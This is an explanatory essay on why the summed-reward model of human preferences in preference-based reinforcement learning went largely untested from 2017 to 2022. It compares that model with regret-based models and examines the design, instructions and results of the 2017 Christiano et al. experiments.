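# Why the Summed-Reward Model of Human Preferences Went Largely Untested from 2017 to 2022

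## What the summed-reward assumption claims and what would test it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action, and receives a number (the reward). A reward function determines that number from the state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over the whole task.

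The reward function therefore defines the task, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where a programmer would have to express the goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings. But people can often recognise good behaviour when they see it, and the 2017 method relies on that. A labeler, the person who gives the feedback, watches two clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Each clip is a segment, a run of consecutive states and actions, and in the 2017 experiments it lasted one to two seconds. The labeler may also call a tie, or decline to judge the pair, which removes it from the data. A neural network learns a reward function that fits the comparisons, and the agent trains on this learned reward while new comparisons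 keep coming in.

To infer rewards from choices between clips, the algorithm needs a model of how a person with some reward function in mind chooses between them. Most work in the area has used the summed-reward assumption, which is that people tend to prefer the clip whose rewards add up to more. The sum is called the clip's partial return because the clip covers only part of the task. As recently as August 2026, *SP3O*, by Assmus, Zhang and Ying, described summed reward as the assumption behind most of the literature.

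The same family of methods, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to train chatbots. The summed-reward assumption matters less there because, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, most language-model applications treat a response as a single decision, which largely removes the differences between models of human preference. The assumption matters most for tasks that take many steps, such as walking, driving or playing a game.

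### The formula and the loss

Write A and B for two clips of equal length and $\hat{r}$ for a candidate reward function. The assumption then takes this form:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{t \in A} \hat{r}(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} \hat{r}(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 between the two sums gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 4 gives about 98%.

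Fitting the reward function means searching for the $\hat{r}$ whose predictions best match what the labelers chose. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu_A \log P(A \text{ preferred to } B) + \mu_B \log P(B \text{ preferred to } A)\big]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the labeler chose A, the values are swapped if the labeler chose B, and both are one half for a tie. A prediction of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 whichever clip the labeler picks. A prediction of 98% gives a loss of about 0.02 when it is right and about 4 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes increase the loss greatly. Researchers can also compute the loss on comparisons left out of the fitting. This held-out fit measures how well a model predicts new choices by the same kind of labeler.

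### The score and the choice rule

The formula combines two claims about people, and much of the later confusion about what researchers had checked comes from treating them as one claim.

One claim of the summed-reward assumption is that a labeler scores a clip only by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Under this assumption, two clips with equal sums are interchangeable, regardless of the agent's starting and ending states or the order of events. Christiano and colleagues noted in a footnote that their formula could be read as assuming the labeler is indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that discounting later rewards would have been equally reasonable.

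The other claim concerns the choice rule, which turns a difference in scores into the probability that the labeler prefers one clip to the other. The logistic version is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It works like the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. The same probabilities result if the labeler perceives the difference in scores plus random noise from a logistic distribution, then picks whichever clip looks better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out this equivalence formally.

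The score and the choice rule can each change without the other. Assmus and colleagues mention that one may replace the logistic with another function and keep the sum. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept the score but modified the choice rule by assuming a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, on the grounds that people keep making some errors even when the gap between two clips is enormous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues vary the score instead. They study three preference models that all use the logistic rule and "differ solely in the segment statistic", meaning the score.

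So evidence against one claim may have no bearing on the other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways in which people violate the Bradley–Terry model: their preferences can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and different annotators want different things. A true cycle is a problem for any model that gives each clip a single score and favours the higher one, so it cannot show that the sum is a worse score than some alternative. Labelers could also follow the logistic rule exactly while scoring the clips by something other than their sums. Even a thorough study of noise or inconsistency in human answers may not test whether people add up rewards.

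### Regret, and two clips on a grid

An obvious candidate for a different score is one that takes account of where a clip leads. The value of a state is the total future reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from there. Regret, the score that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, uses these values. In a deterministic task, where each action has one fixed outcome, the definition is:

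$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

$V^*(\text{start})$ is the best total reward available when the clip begins. The bracket is the reward the agent collected during the clip plus the best total still available when it ends. The difference is the reward the agent lost through its actions, which is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. The regret model keeps the logistic rule but replaces summed reward with regret, so the probability that the labeler prefers A is $\text{logistic}(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))$.

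The smallest useful example is an agent on a grid that receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Suppose two clips both begin six steps from the goal. In clip A the agent takes two steps toward the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away.

| | Clip A: toward the goal | Clip B: away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start-state value | −6 | −6 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
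| End-state value | −4 | −8 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Both partial returns are −2, so the summed-reward formula predicts an even split. The regrets differ by 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose clip A about 98% of the time. Most people would presumably pick clip A. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives this example, including the regrets of 0 and 4. The distance of six steps is arbitrary and serves to show the arithmetic; any other distance of at least two gives the same regrets.

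The regret model's 98% depends on the scale of the rewards, while the summed-reward model predicts 50% at every scale. If the reward for each step were −0.1 instead of −1, the regrets would differ by only 0.4 and the regret model would predict about 60%, although the best route to the goal would be the same. A fair comparison therefore has to fit a separate scaling factor for each model to the choices, or the result will depend on arbitrary units.

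Ties of this kind also occur without step costs. *RoDiF* (2026), a paper on training robot policies from unreliable feedback, points out that when reward arrives only at the goal, two clips that both stop short of it have equal returns, even if the agent was approaching the goal in one and retreating in the other. The sum can also favour the worse clip. Knox and colleagues describe a clip of a car speeding toward a brick wall that ends just before the crash, so its partial return is 0. In the other clip, a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape, so its partial return is negative.

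*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses another alternative to summed reward, the bootstrapped return, which adds a value for the end state to the partial return but, unlike regret, subtracts nothing for the start state. Assmus and colleagues also add a value at the end of the clip, but they base it on how the agent in the clip is likely to carry on, because a labeler may not know what the best possible behaviour is. That is a reasonable worry about regret, whose definition assumes that people can tell good play from bad. When both clips begin in the same state, the start-state value cancels, and regret and the bootstrapped return agree if they use the same end-state values. The clips in the 2017 experiments generally began in different states, so the start matters, because an agent that begins in a bad position and recovers may deserve credit that regret would give it and the other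 two scores would not.

### What a direct test needs

A direct test of the score compares how well summed reward and a rival score predict people's choices. Such a test has four requirements.

1. **Human choices.** The standard simulated labeler, a program that answers comparison queries from a known reward function, picks the clip with the larger sum. Its answers agree with the assumption by construction.

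2. **A ground-truth reward that both the experimenter and the labeler know.** The experimenter needs it to compute the partial returns and regrets. The labeler needs it because otherwise an unexpected choice may only mean that the labeler was after something else.

3. **A rival model.** The choice rule allows for noise, so no single answer contradicts the summed-reward formula, and a loss of 0.6, say, has no pass mark attached to it. It becomes informative next to the loss of another model on the same choices.

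4. **Pairs on which the models disagree.** In a deterministic task, if two clips start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, regret and the sum give identical predictions. A million comparisons of that kind would not separate them.

The least obvious requirement is a known reward. It is needed because a reward learned from human comparisons can fit held-out choices very well under the summed-reward formula even when the labelers are judging by regret. Regret, like reward, is summed over the steps of a clip. In the grid example, each step toward the goal has a regret of 0 and each step away has a regret of 2. A neural network that can assign any number to any state and action can therefore learn 0 and −2, add them up, and predict the choices of a labeler who prefers lower regret. The network would have learned negated regrets instead of the true reward, which is −1 for every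 step in either direction, and a researcher who didn't know the true reward couldn't notice the difference.

### Why a high policy return is not such a test

Researchers usually judged these systems by training an agent on the learned reward and examining its behavior, which *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) described as common practice. Where a ground-truth reward exists, they can also measure the policy return, which is how much of that reward the agent collects. This is a sensible measure for anyone who wants a working agent.

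A policy's return is weak evidence about its labelers. In the grid, an agent that trains on the mistaken reward of 0 for steps toward the goal and −2 for steps away will walk straight to the goal and collect the highest possible ground-truth reward. It does so even though the summed-reward assumption was wrong about its labelers, who never compared partial returns. Many different reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, so measuring that behaviour cannot single out one of them.

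The inference can also fail in the other direction. Labelers might add up rewards exactly as the formula says, and the agent might still perform badly because the training algorithm got stuck. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argued in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that judging a learned reward by the resulting policy cannot distinguish a reward that misrepresents what users want from a failure to optimise that reward. They added that the method is informative only about the environment used for the evaluation. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that researchers mostly evaluated the policy trained alongside the reward function, which can hide the reward function's inability to train a new agent from scratch.

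These criticisms concern the learned reward, and policy return is an even less direct test of the model of human choice. A high return does rule out the possibility that labelers' choices were unrelated to the task's reward, since the agents would hardly have learned the tasks otherwise. But it cannot separate two scores that recommend the same actions, as the sum and its most plausible rivals often do.

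### The question

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning used the summed-reward assumption from June 2017, and some early checks bore on it indirectly. Christiano and colleagues held out some of their comparisons to validate the reward network, and they compared agents that learned from people with agents that learned from a simulated labeler. Neither check compared the partial return with another score. A comparison that meets all four requirements appeared in June 2022. The question is why a popular method relied for five years on a claim about how people choose that had not been tested directly against a rival, on human choices, under a reward that the labelers knew.

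It is seldom clear from papers why a test was not run, so any answer rests largely on inference from how the studies were designed. There are four possible reasons. The method succeeded on benchmark tasks, so no obvious failure drew attention to the assumption. Labelers were instructed to judge only what happened within the clip, which may have made their choices fit the summed-reward model better. Studies evaluated methods by policy return, so a method could score well without describing the labelers correctly. Finally, a direct test needed human choices made under a reward that the labelers understood, and such data were scarce.

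## 2017: the experiment that spread the assumption, and how its success was measured

### Where the equation came from

The choice rule in the 2017 method is much older than deep reinforcement learning. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in a study of chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 while working on taste tests. In one example from their paper, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs fed three diets. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) explains that people judge tastes and smells more easily with only a few samples at a time, because their senses tire.

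The model gives every item a positive number $\pi$, its worth:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

With $\log \pi$ as the score, this is the logistic formula from the previous section. A statistician estimates the worths from the comparisons as free parameters, and the model doesn't explain why one roast is worth more than another. The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an axiom implying that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Christiano and colleagues present their equation as a special case of this tradition, citing Luce and a 1957 paper by Roger Shepard.

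A pork roast has no time steps to add up. The sum enters when one replaces the free worth of each item with a function of the rewards inside a clip:

$$\pi_{\text{clip}} = \exp\Big(\sum_{t \in \text{clip}} \hat{r}(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

Replacing each clip's worth with a sum of per-step rewards solves two practical problems. One taste test in Bradley's chapter has 372 judgments of only four products, which is plenty for estimating four worths. But clips of an agent's behaviour are nearly all different, so estimating a separate worth for each wouldn't help predict the worth of the next one. The agent also needs a reward at every step, and a score for a whole clip doesn't supply one. These are reasons of convenience, and they leave open whether labelers add anything up.

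The older literature did include tests of the model. Bradley thought statisticians had a duty to test their models where they could, and in 1954 he proposed a test that compares the free-worth model with a looser one, in which every pair of items has its own probability. He found no reason to doubt the model on the taste data, and he reported that it usually fits data on food and consumer products. However, the test relies on many comparisons of the same pair, and pairs rarely repeat in a stream of new clips. A good fit with free worths also doesn't show that the model fits when each worth must equal a sum of rewards.

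The other ingredient was the query, in which someone compares two short clips. Christiano and colleagues say they closely followed *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) here. But the 2012 paper scored clips differently. In its model, the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like what this policy would have done from the same starting state. The score is the expected distance between the clip and the target behaviour, summed over the steps. The choice rule also uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, but this matters little, since Hamilton and colleagues note that the two rules usually give very similar fits.

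In the grid example from the previous section, if both clips start in the same square and the target policy heads for the goal, the clip that moves toward the goal is much closer to that policy than the clip that moves away. The 2012 score therefore differs between two clips that have the same summed reward. So the format came from work in which the expert's choice did not depend on the sum of rewards.

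The 2012 experiments could not have shown whether people choose in this way either. A program answered the queries using a hand-designed target policy, and its answers followed the same model that the learner used to interpret them. Wilson and colleagues measured success by the return of the learned policy on four small control tasks, including balancing a bicycle. Christiano and colleagues pointed to the synthetic feedback as a limitation and wrote that it was unclear whether the method could work with real people. They replaced the program with human labelers. They also dropped the common starting state because they did not assume that they could reset the system to any state, and they acknowledged that this makes human comparisons harder to interpret.

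At the same time, a robotics group was learning from people's comparisons of trajectories, with autonomous driving as the test domain (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, July 2017). In a later paper from the group, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues say they follow the 2017 paper, among others, in treating reward as a weighted combination of features such as speed and distance from the lane centre. They score a trajectory by summing its weighted features over time, and convert scores into probabilities with the same exponential rule. If their account is right, a version of the summed-reward assumption was already in use in robotics when the deep-learning version appeared.

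In practice, the robotics version held somewhat less strictly to a sum over steps. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) defines features over a whole trajectory, which need not be sums. Palan and colleagues themselves use the lander's final distance from the pad as a feature in a moon-landing task. A score with that feature can give special weight to where a trajectory ends, which an ordinary sum over steps cannot do.

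### How the 2017 system worked

Christiano and colleagues' system ran three processes at the same time. The first ran the agent in its environment and used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust its policy to collect more predicted reward. The second cut clips from the agent's recent behaviour, paired them, and sent the pairs to labelers to compare. The third fitted the reward network to all the comparisons so far and passed the updated network back to the agent. No process waited for the others, so the labelers kept seeing new behaviour as the agent improved.

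The reward network was an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, and the system normalised and averaged their outputs. To choose queries, the system drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those for which the networks' predictions of the labeler's answer differed most.

Choosing pairs on which the networks' predictions differed was a sensible way to find informative questions, though it hurt performance on some tasks. It did not test the summed-reward formula itself, because every network in the ensemble used that formula and their predictions differed only through the rewards they assigned to particular states and actions. If all three networks gave two clips equal sums, the pair would have low priority, even if any labeler would have firmly preferred one clip.

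The 10% random-error term changed the predicted probability to

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = 0.05 + 0.9 \times \text{logistic}(\text{difference in sums})$$

The prediction could therefore never fall below 5% or rise above 95%. With the plain logistic formula, the loss on a single surprising answer grows without limit as the difference in sums grows, but with the error term it cannot exceed about 3. This reduces the effect on the fit of accidental key presses, and also of deliberate answers based on something other than the sum, because part of any such disagreement is attributed to error. Christiano and colleagues fixed the error rate at 10% rather than estimating it from the answers.

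They also acknowledged that the score involved a choice. The footnote on discounting mentions that the labeler's own discount function could be inferred from the data. That would have tested one alternative, though a narrow one, because discounting changes the weight of events within a clip but still ignores where the clip leads. The two grid clips, with a reward of −1 at every step, would tie under any discount.

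For each network, the authors held out a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37%. They adjusted the regularisation, which limits how much a network memorises its training data, to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This ratio helps detect overfitting, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts people's choices. A training loss of 0.10 with a held-out loss of 0.12 would mean that the model predicts the labelers almost perfectly. Losses of 0.55 and 0.66 have the same ratio but would mean that it does little better than a coin toss. The paper gives no held-out accuracy or loss for human choices, so readers can't tell how well the model predicted them.

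The authors also tested six variants of their system to see which parts mattered. They tried random queries, a single network, comparisons from the start of training only, weaker regularisation, single-step clips, and fitting the network to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons. No variant kept the comparisons and replaced the sum with another score. Such a variant would have shown nothing about people unless the authors had also switched to human labels, because the agents in all six tests learned from simulated labels, which follow the sum by construction.

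### A success criterion that contains the assumption

Christiano and colleagues set out two ways to evaluate their agents. The quantitative one begins with a definition. A reward function $r$ generates a labeler's preferences if the labeler prefers clip A to clip B whenever

$$\sum_{t \in A} r(o_t, a_t) > \sum_{t \in B} r(o_t, a_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$. This is the summed-reward assumption in its strictest form, without any allowance for noise. The argument then goes as follows. If $r$ generates the labeler's preferences, an agent that satisfies the labeler ought to collect a lot of $r$. So if the experimenters know $r$, they can measure success by the amount of $r$ that the agent collects.

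The argument is valid, and the assumption is its premise. For the benchmark tasks, $r$ was the reward function that came with each task, which the experimenters had edited for most of them. The labelers never saw $r$ and worked from short written instructions. The experimenters did not use the data to test whether $r$ generated the labelers' preferences, in the sense of the definition. They measured how much reward the agents collected under $r$. A high score means that the agents did well at the benchmark, but it also measures how well they satisfied the labelers only if the assumption holds.

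The agents could still have failed, and on one game the agent with human labels did. But policy return cannot single out one score, so no result could have counted against the sum in particular.

The qualitative evaluation covered goals that had no reward function. The authors described a behaviour in words, gave the feedback themselves, and published videos of the results. With 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips. They also taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and an agent in the driving game Enduro to keep level with other cars. These are the paper's most persuasive demonstrations that the method is useful, but they have no bearing on the score because the goals had no known reward.

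### Results on robots and Atari games

The benchmark experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For each task, Christiano and colleagues compared an agent that learned from people with agents that learned from a simulated labeler and with an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

| | Robot tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
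| Human labels against simulated labels | Between half as efficient and equally efficient | Similar or slightly worse on most games, and often comparable to 40% fewer simulated labels |
| Runs behind each human curve | 1 | 1 |
| Runs behind each simulated curve | 5 | 3 |
| Where human labels did notably well | Ant | Enduro |
| Clearest failure with human labels | None reported | Qbert |

With 700 labels the robot agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on every task. With 1,400 simulated labels they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The authors suggested this might be because the learned reward gave credit to all behaviour that usually leads to high reward, which makes learning easier.

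The Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated labels matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on simulated labels improved a lot but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level.

Labelers took three to five seconds to answer an average query, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human work. Most labelers were contractors who didn't know the algorithm, but an author labeled two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

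### The gap between human and simulated labelers

The paper comes closest to checking the assumption when it compares human labelers with a simulated one. The simulated labeler's curve shows how well an agent learns when the assumption holds exactly and the labeler makes no mistakes. If people had chosen in a completely different way, the human curves would probably look very different, and mostly they don't. This is some evidence that people tended to choose the option with the higher true sum of rewards.

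It is hard to get more out of the comparison than that. With a single human run per task, nobody can say how much of a gap on a given task was luck, and Christiano and colleagues themselves observed that training on learned rewards was less stable than ordinary training. The gap also combines everything that distinguishes a person from the program. For the weaker results on Atari, the authors suggested three causes:

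- labelers made errors;
- different contractors labeling the same run were inconsistent with one another;
- labels came in at an uneven rate, which could concentrate them in a narrow part of the game.

All three are plausible, and the authors presented them as possibilities. A wrong model of the score would also produce such a gap. If labelers gave extra weight to how a clip ends, the same situation would count for more at the end of a clip than at the start. The reward network has to assign a situation the same number wherever it occurs, so it would learn a value in between, and each human label would improve it less than a simulated label does. The resulting gap would look like the effect of human error. There is no evidence that the labelers did this, but the learning curves could not have shown it if they had.

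The explanation for Qbert was that short clips of the game can be confusing and difficult to evaluate. The Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, so perhaps the labelers couldn't make out what was happening. But if they could follow the events and still found the clips hard to judge, they may have wanted to know what came before or after. Under the summed-reward assumption, nothing outside the clip should affect the choice.

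Human labels did better than expected on Ant and Enduro, which the authors attributed to reward shaping, the use of intermediate rewards to guide an agent toward the goal. Ant is a four-legged robot, and labelers had instructions to favour clips in which it stood upright. The task's own reward included a similar bonus, but the authors judged it less useful. The labelers seem to have had a different reward in mind from the task's own, but they could still have been adding that reward up.

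In Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom finds out what the game rewards. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that the human labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing cars. If no car is passed in either of two clips and the game gives no reward, their true sums are equal and the simulated labeler calls a tie. A person who sees the agent closing in on a car in one clip and falling back in the other would pick the first. The paper's description therefore implies that human choices on Enduro did not simply follow the sum of the game's reward.

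This behaviour has two possible explanations. The labelers may have had a richer reward in mind, with credit for getting closer to the cars ahead, and summed it over each clip as the formula requires. Or they may have cared only about passing cars and preferred the clip that was more likely to lead to a pass, in which case they were judging the value of the end state. Either way, the reward network would learn to reward progress and the agent would learn faster. The experiment did not establish which reward the labelers had in mind, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

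The researchers could have learned more from the same data. They had human choices and, for the benchmark tasks, the true reward of every clip, so they could have counted how often people picked the clip with the larger summed reward. They could also have given the simulated labeler a human error rate to see how much of the gap remained. The paper contains neither analysis. Fitting regret would have been harder because it requires the value of the best possible behaviour from any state, which nobody can calculate exactly for simulated robots and Atari games.

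### Why policy return was a reasonable target

Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, so it would be unfair to read their 2017 paper as a failed study of human judgement. They followed the basic approach of Riad Akrour and co-authors, whose work in 2012 and 2014 relied on hand-coded features and dealt with small discrete problems and continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari agents learned from screen images. Nobody yet knew whether a person could supply enough feedback to train such agents at all.

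The policy's return is the right measure for that question. It puts agents with and without access to the true reward on one scale and lets readers work out how much the feedback is worth. The labelers gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The authors estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Held-out accuracies would not have shown whether the approach was affordable or whether the agents could play.

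Training an agent also exposes faults in a reward network that a test of its predictions can miss. When the reward network for Pong learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless rallies. A reward network might predict choices between early clips very well and still produce this behavior, because the agent later reaches situations those clips didn't cover.

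The agents' success gave other researchers a good reason to adopt the whole method, including its equation. In their survey of the field, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) introduced summed reward as an intuition, writing that the probability of preferring a segment "could depend on the total reward summed over the trajectory". They cited the 2017 paper, where the sum had been a modelling choice.

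## What the 2017 labelers were told, and why the tasks could hide a misfit

The contractors in the 2017 experiments chose between clips using written instructions, which Christiano and colleagues printed in full in an appendix. The wording matters because it can move people's choices closer to the summed-reward formula or further from it.

### The instructions

Contractors saw pairs of clips and had to choose the one "in which better things happen". For the robot tasks, they also had to judge only events they saw in the clip. A short guide described good behaviour for each robot.

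| Task | Which clip is better |
|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker | The one where the robot's centre moves further right; if roughly tied, the one where the centre is higher |
| Swimmer, Cheetah | The one where the robot moves right faster |
| Ant | The one where the robot stands upright or, failing that, has its centre higher; if tied, the one where it moves right faster |
| Reacher | The one where the arm stays closer to a target |
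| Pendulum | The one where the pendulum points roughly up |
| Double pendulum | The one where both pendulums point roughly up and the cart stays near the middle of the track |

The Atari instructions were more demanding. Contractors first had to play the game themselves for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about. The guide then described good and bad play for each game in a line or so. In BeamRider, for example, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad.

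Here too, contractors were to judge only the actions they witnessed. Under a rule that the robot instructions lacked, they were also to ignore how the agent got into its situation, so an agent deserved no credit for having more lives left or being on a more advanced level. According to a list of common questions, contractors were to treat a clip that began after the agent had died as average play, neither good nor bad, but a clip that showed the death was definitely bad.

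### Defining the task and restricting the judgement

These instructions could improve the fit of the summed-reward formula in two ways. They defined the task by listing what counted as good, and they restricted what contractors could take into account.

The definitions measure progress in each robot task by speed, height or distance to a target, which a labeler can see at every moment of a clip. The labeler can therefore judge a clip by roughly how much of the good quantity it contains, which is close to adding up a reward. Hopper and Walker use ranked criteria rather than a sum, but a reward with a large weight on moving right and a small weight on height would give nearly the same answers.

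Some of the criteria also treat a robot's future prospects as present reward. For a running robot, being upright matters largely because a robot on its back can't run. Contractors who picked the upright Ant may have been thinking about what it could do next or just following the guide, and a function that rewards being upright would fit their choices either way.

The guides for Reacher and the double pendulum also told contractors how to combine the moments of a clip. Being near the target for a while and far from it for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. Suppose one clip spends half its time at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1. If the reward is minus the distance, both clips average −1 per step. If it is minus the squared distance, the steady clip still averages −1, but the other averages −2. A summed reward can therefore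 follow the instruction, but only if it penalises large distances more than proportionally. Christiano and colleagues describe the benchmark rewards as linear in distances, so contractors who followed the guide were probably using a slightly different reward from the official one.

The restrictions affect how labelers use a reward they already have in mind. The rule about witnessed events discourages them from judging where a clip leads. If a robot is tilting badly when the clip cuts off, a labeler who follows the rule strictly should ignore the fall that is about to happen. The rule therefore favours judging clips by summed reward rather than by regret.

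Regret gives an agent no credit for starting with three lives instead of one, though the bootstrapped return would. The Atari rule about the agent's situation therefore favours the sum over regret only if contractors thought it also meant ignoring whether the situation got better or worse during the clip. The instruction to focus on the clip itself may have encouraged that reading.

The advice about dead agents does contradict the regret model. A dead agent's actions change nothing, so every action is as good as the best one and the clip has zero regret, the same as perfect play. Contractors had to call the clip average, which fits a partial return of zero much better in a game with both gains and losses. Few people would likely have ranked a dead agent equal to a perfect one even without this advice, so it probably changed few answers.

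Other parts of the instructions encouraged labelers to consider more than the summed reward within a clip. If the double pendulum had fallen, the cart was supposed to try to swing it back up, which gives credit for heading toward a better state before reaching it. Five minutes of play also teaches people which situations are dangerous, which they need to know to judge where a clip leads. On Enduro, the guide mentioned only passing cars and not getting passed, yet contractors rewarded progress toward a pass, so the restrictions may not have stopped people from looking ahead.

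One could separate the effect of the definitions from that of the restrictions by having one group judge clips with the restrictions and another group judge the same clips without them. Christiano and colleagues report no such comparison. If the restrictions made contractors add up rewards, the formula described those contractors well but might describe people without such instructions poorly. If the definitions mattered instead, the contractors could have been judging by regret all along, because the summed-reward and regret models usually predict the same choices on tasks defined as visible progress.

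### A running robot

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Write $\Delta V$ for the change in state value over a clip, $V^*(\text{end}) - V^*(\text{start})$. For deterministic tasks, Knox and colleagues rearrange the definition of regret to get

$$\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A) = \Big[\sum_A r - \sum_B r\Big] + \Big[\Delta V(A) - \Delta V(B)\Big]$$

The regret model feeds the left-hand side into the logistic function, while the summed-reward model feeds in the first bracket on the right. The models therefore differ only by the second bracket, and they make identical predictions if both clips change the agent's prospects by the same amount.

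In a running task the second bracket is usually small. A robot in mid-stride has much the same future at the twenty-metre mark as at the ten-metre mark, because the track ahead looks the same and the robot can keep running. If the episode has a time limit, the remaining time shrinks by the same amount during any two clips of the same length.

Suppose a robot's reward is the distance it moves to the right. It gains 3 in clip A and 1 in clip B, and state values hardly change in either. Both models then predict that people choose A about 88% of the time. Now suppose clip A ends with the robot falling over, and that having to get up again will reduce its later reward by 5.

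| | A keeps running | A falls at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in partial returns (A minus B) | 2 | 2 |
| Difference in state-value change (A minus B) | 0 | −5 |
| Chance of choosing A, summed reward | 88% | 88% |
| Chance of choosing A, regret | 88% | 5% |

The two models disagree this clearly only if the fall greatly reduces future reward. If recovery reduced it by only 1, the regret model would still favour A, at about 73%. Telling 73% from 88% takes a fair number of comparisons, and giving each model its own scaling factor would remove some of the gap. The models favour different clips only when the difference in state-value change has the opposite sign to the difference in sums and is larger in magnitude.

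Clips with falls were presumably common in 2017, at least early on, since a quarter of the robot comparisons came from an untrained policy. Many of these pairs would have shown a struggling robot on both sides, so the changes in value would roughly cancel. Where a fall did make the two models predict different choices, the written criteria could determine the answer. Under the Hopper guide, a contractor should choose clip A because its robot moved further right, but under the Ant guide the same contractor might well choose clip B because its robot stayed upright. Choosing B matches the regret model's prediction, but a contractor could do so just by applying the written criterion to what is on the screen.

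If contractors disliked falls because of their consequences, the reward network could still fit their preferences by learning a large negative reward for the moments when the robot visibly topples, much as it could fit preferences based on regret in the grid example.

### Clip length and torque penalties

The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task, and the Atari clips lasted 25 steps. Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths to save labelers' time. They aimed for the shortest length at which answering time grew in proportion to clip length, because with very short clips people needed a while just to understand the situation. Longer clips gave more information in total but less per frame.

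Short clips make some models of choice hard to tell apart. A 1.7-second Atari clip probably contains one or two notable events at most, and Christiano and colleagues mention that fairly often neither clip in a pair contained any reward. If one clip shows the agent hitting a ship and the other shows nothing, people will choose the hit whether they add up events, remember only the best moment, or go by how the clip ends. In longer clips, which mix good and bad events, these ways of judging can lead to different choices.

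It is less clear that short clips hide the difference between the sum and regret. They are less likely to contain a fall, which reduces disagreement. But when a fall does occur, most of the lost reward comes after the clip ends, where regret counts it and the sum does not. A ten-second clip would show the robot lying on the ground and gaining nothing, so its partial return would drop as well. Knox and colleagues ran simulations in which each model learned from choices it had generated. When the choices were free of noise, the regret model learned better reward functions from clips of a few steps, and the two models did about equally well with clips of 20 steps. These simulations measured learning, not human choice, but they give reason to doubt that short clips generally protect the summed-reward assumption.

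Christiano and colleagues removed a different kind of mismatch by changing the robots' rewards. The standard versions of the tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. A person watching a video can't see torques, so the researchers judged that these rewards represented human preferences poorly and removed the penalty. If they had kept it, the simulated labeler would have ranked a robot with smaller torques above one that covered the same distance with larger torques, while people would have rated the two equally.

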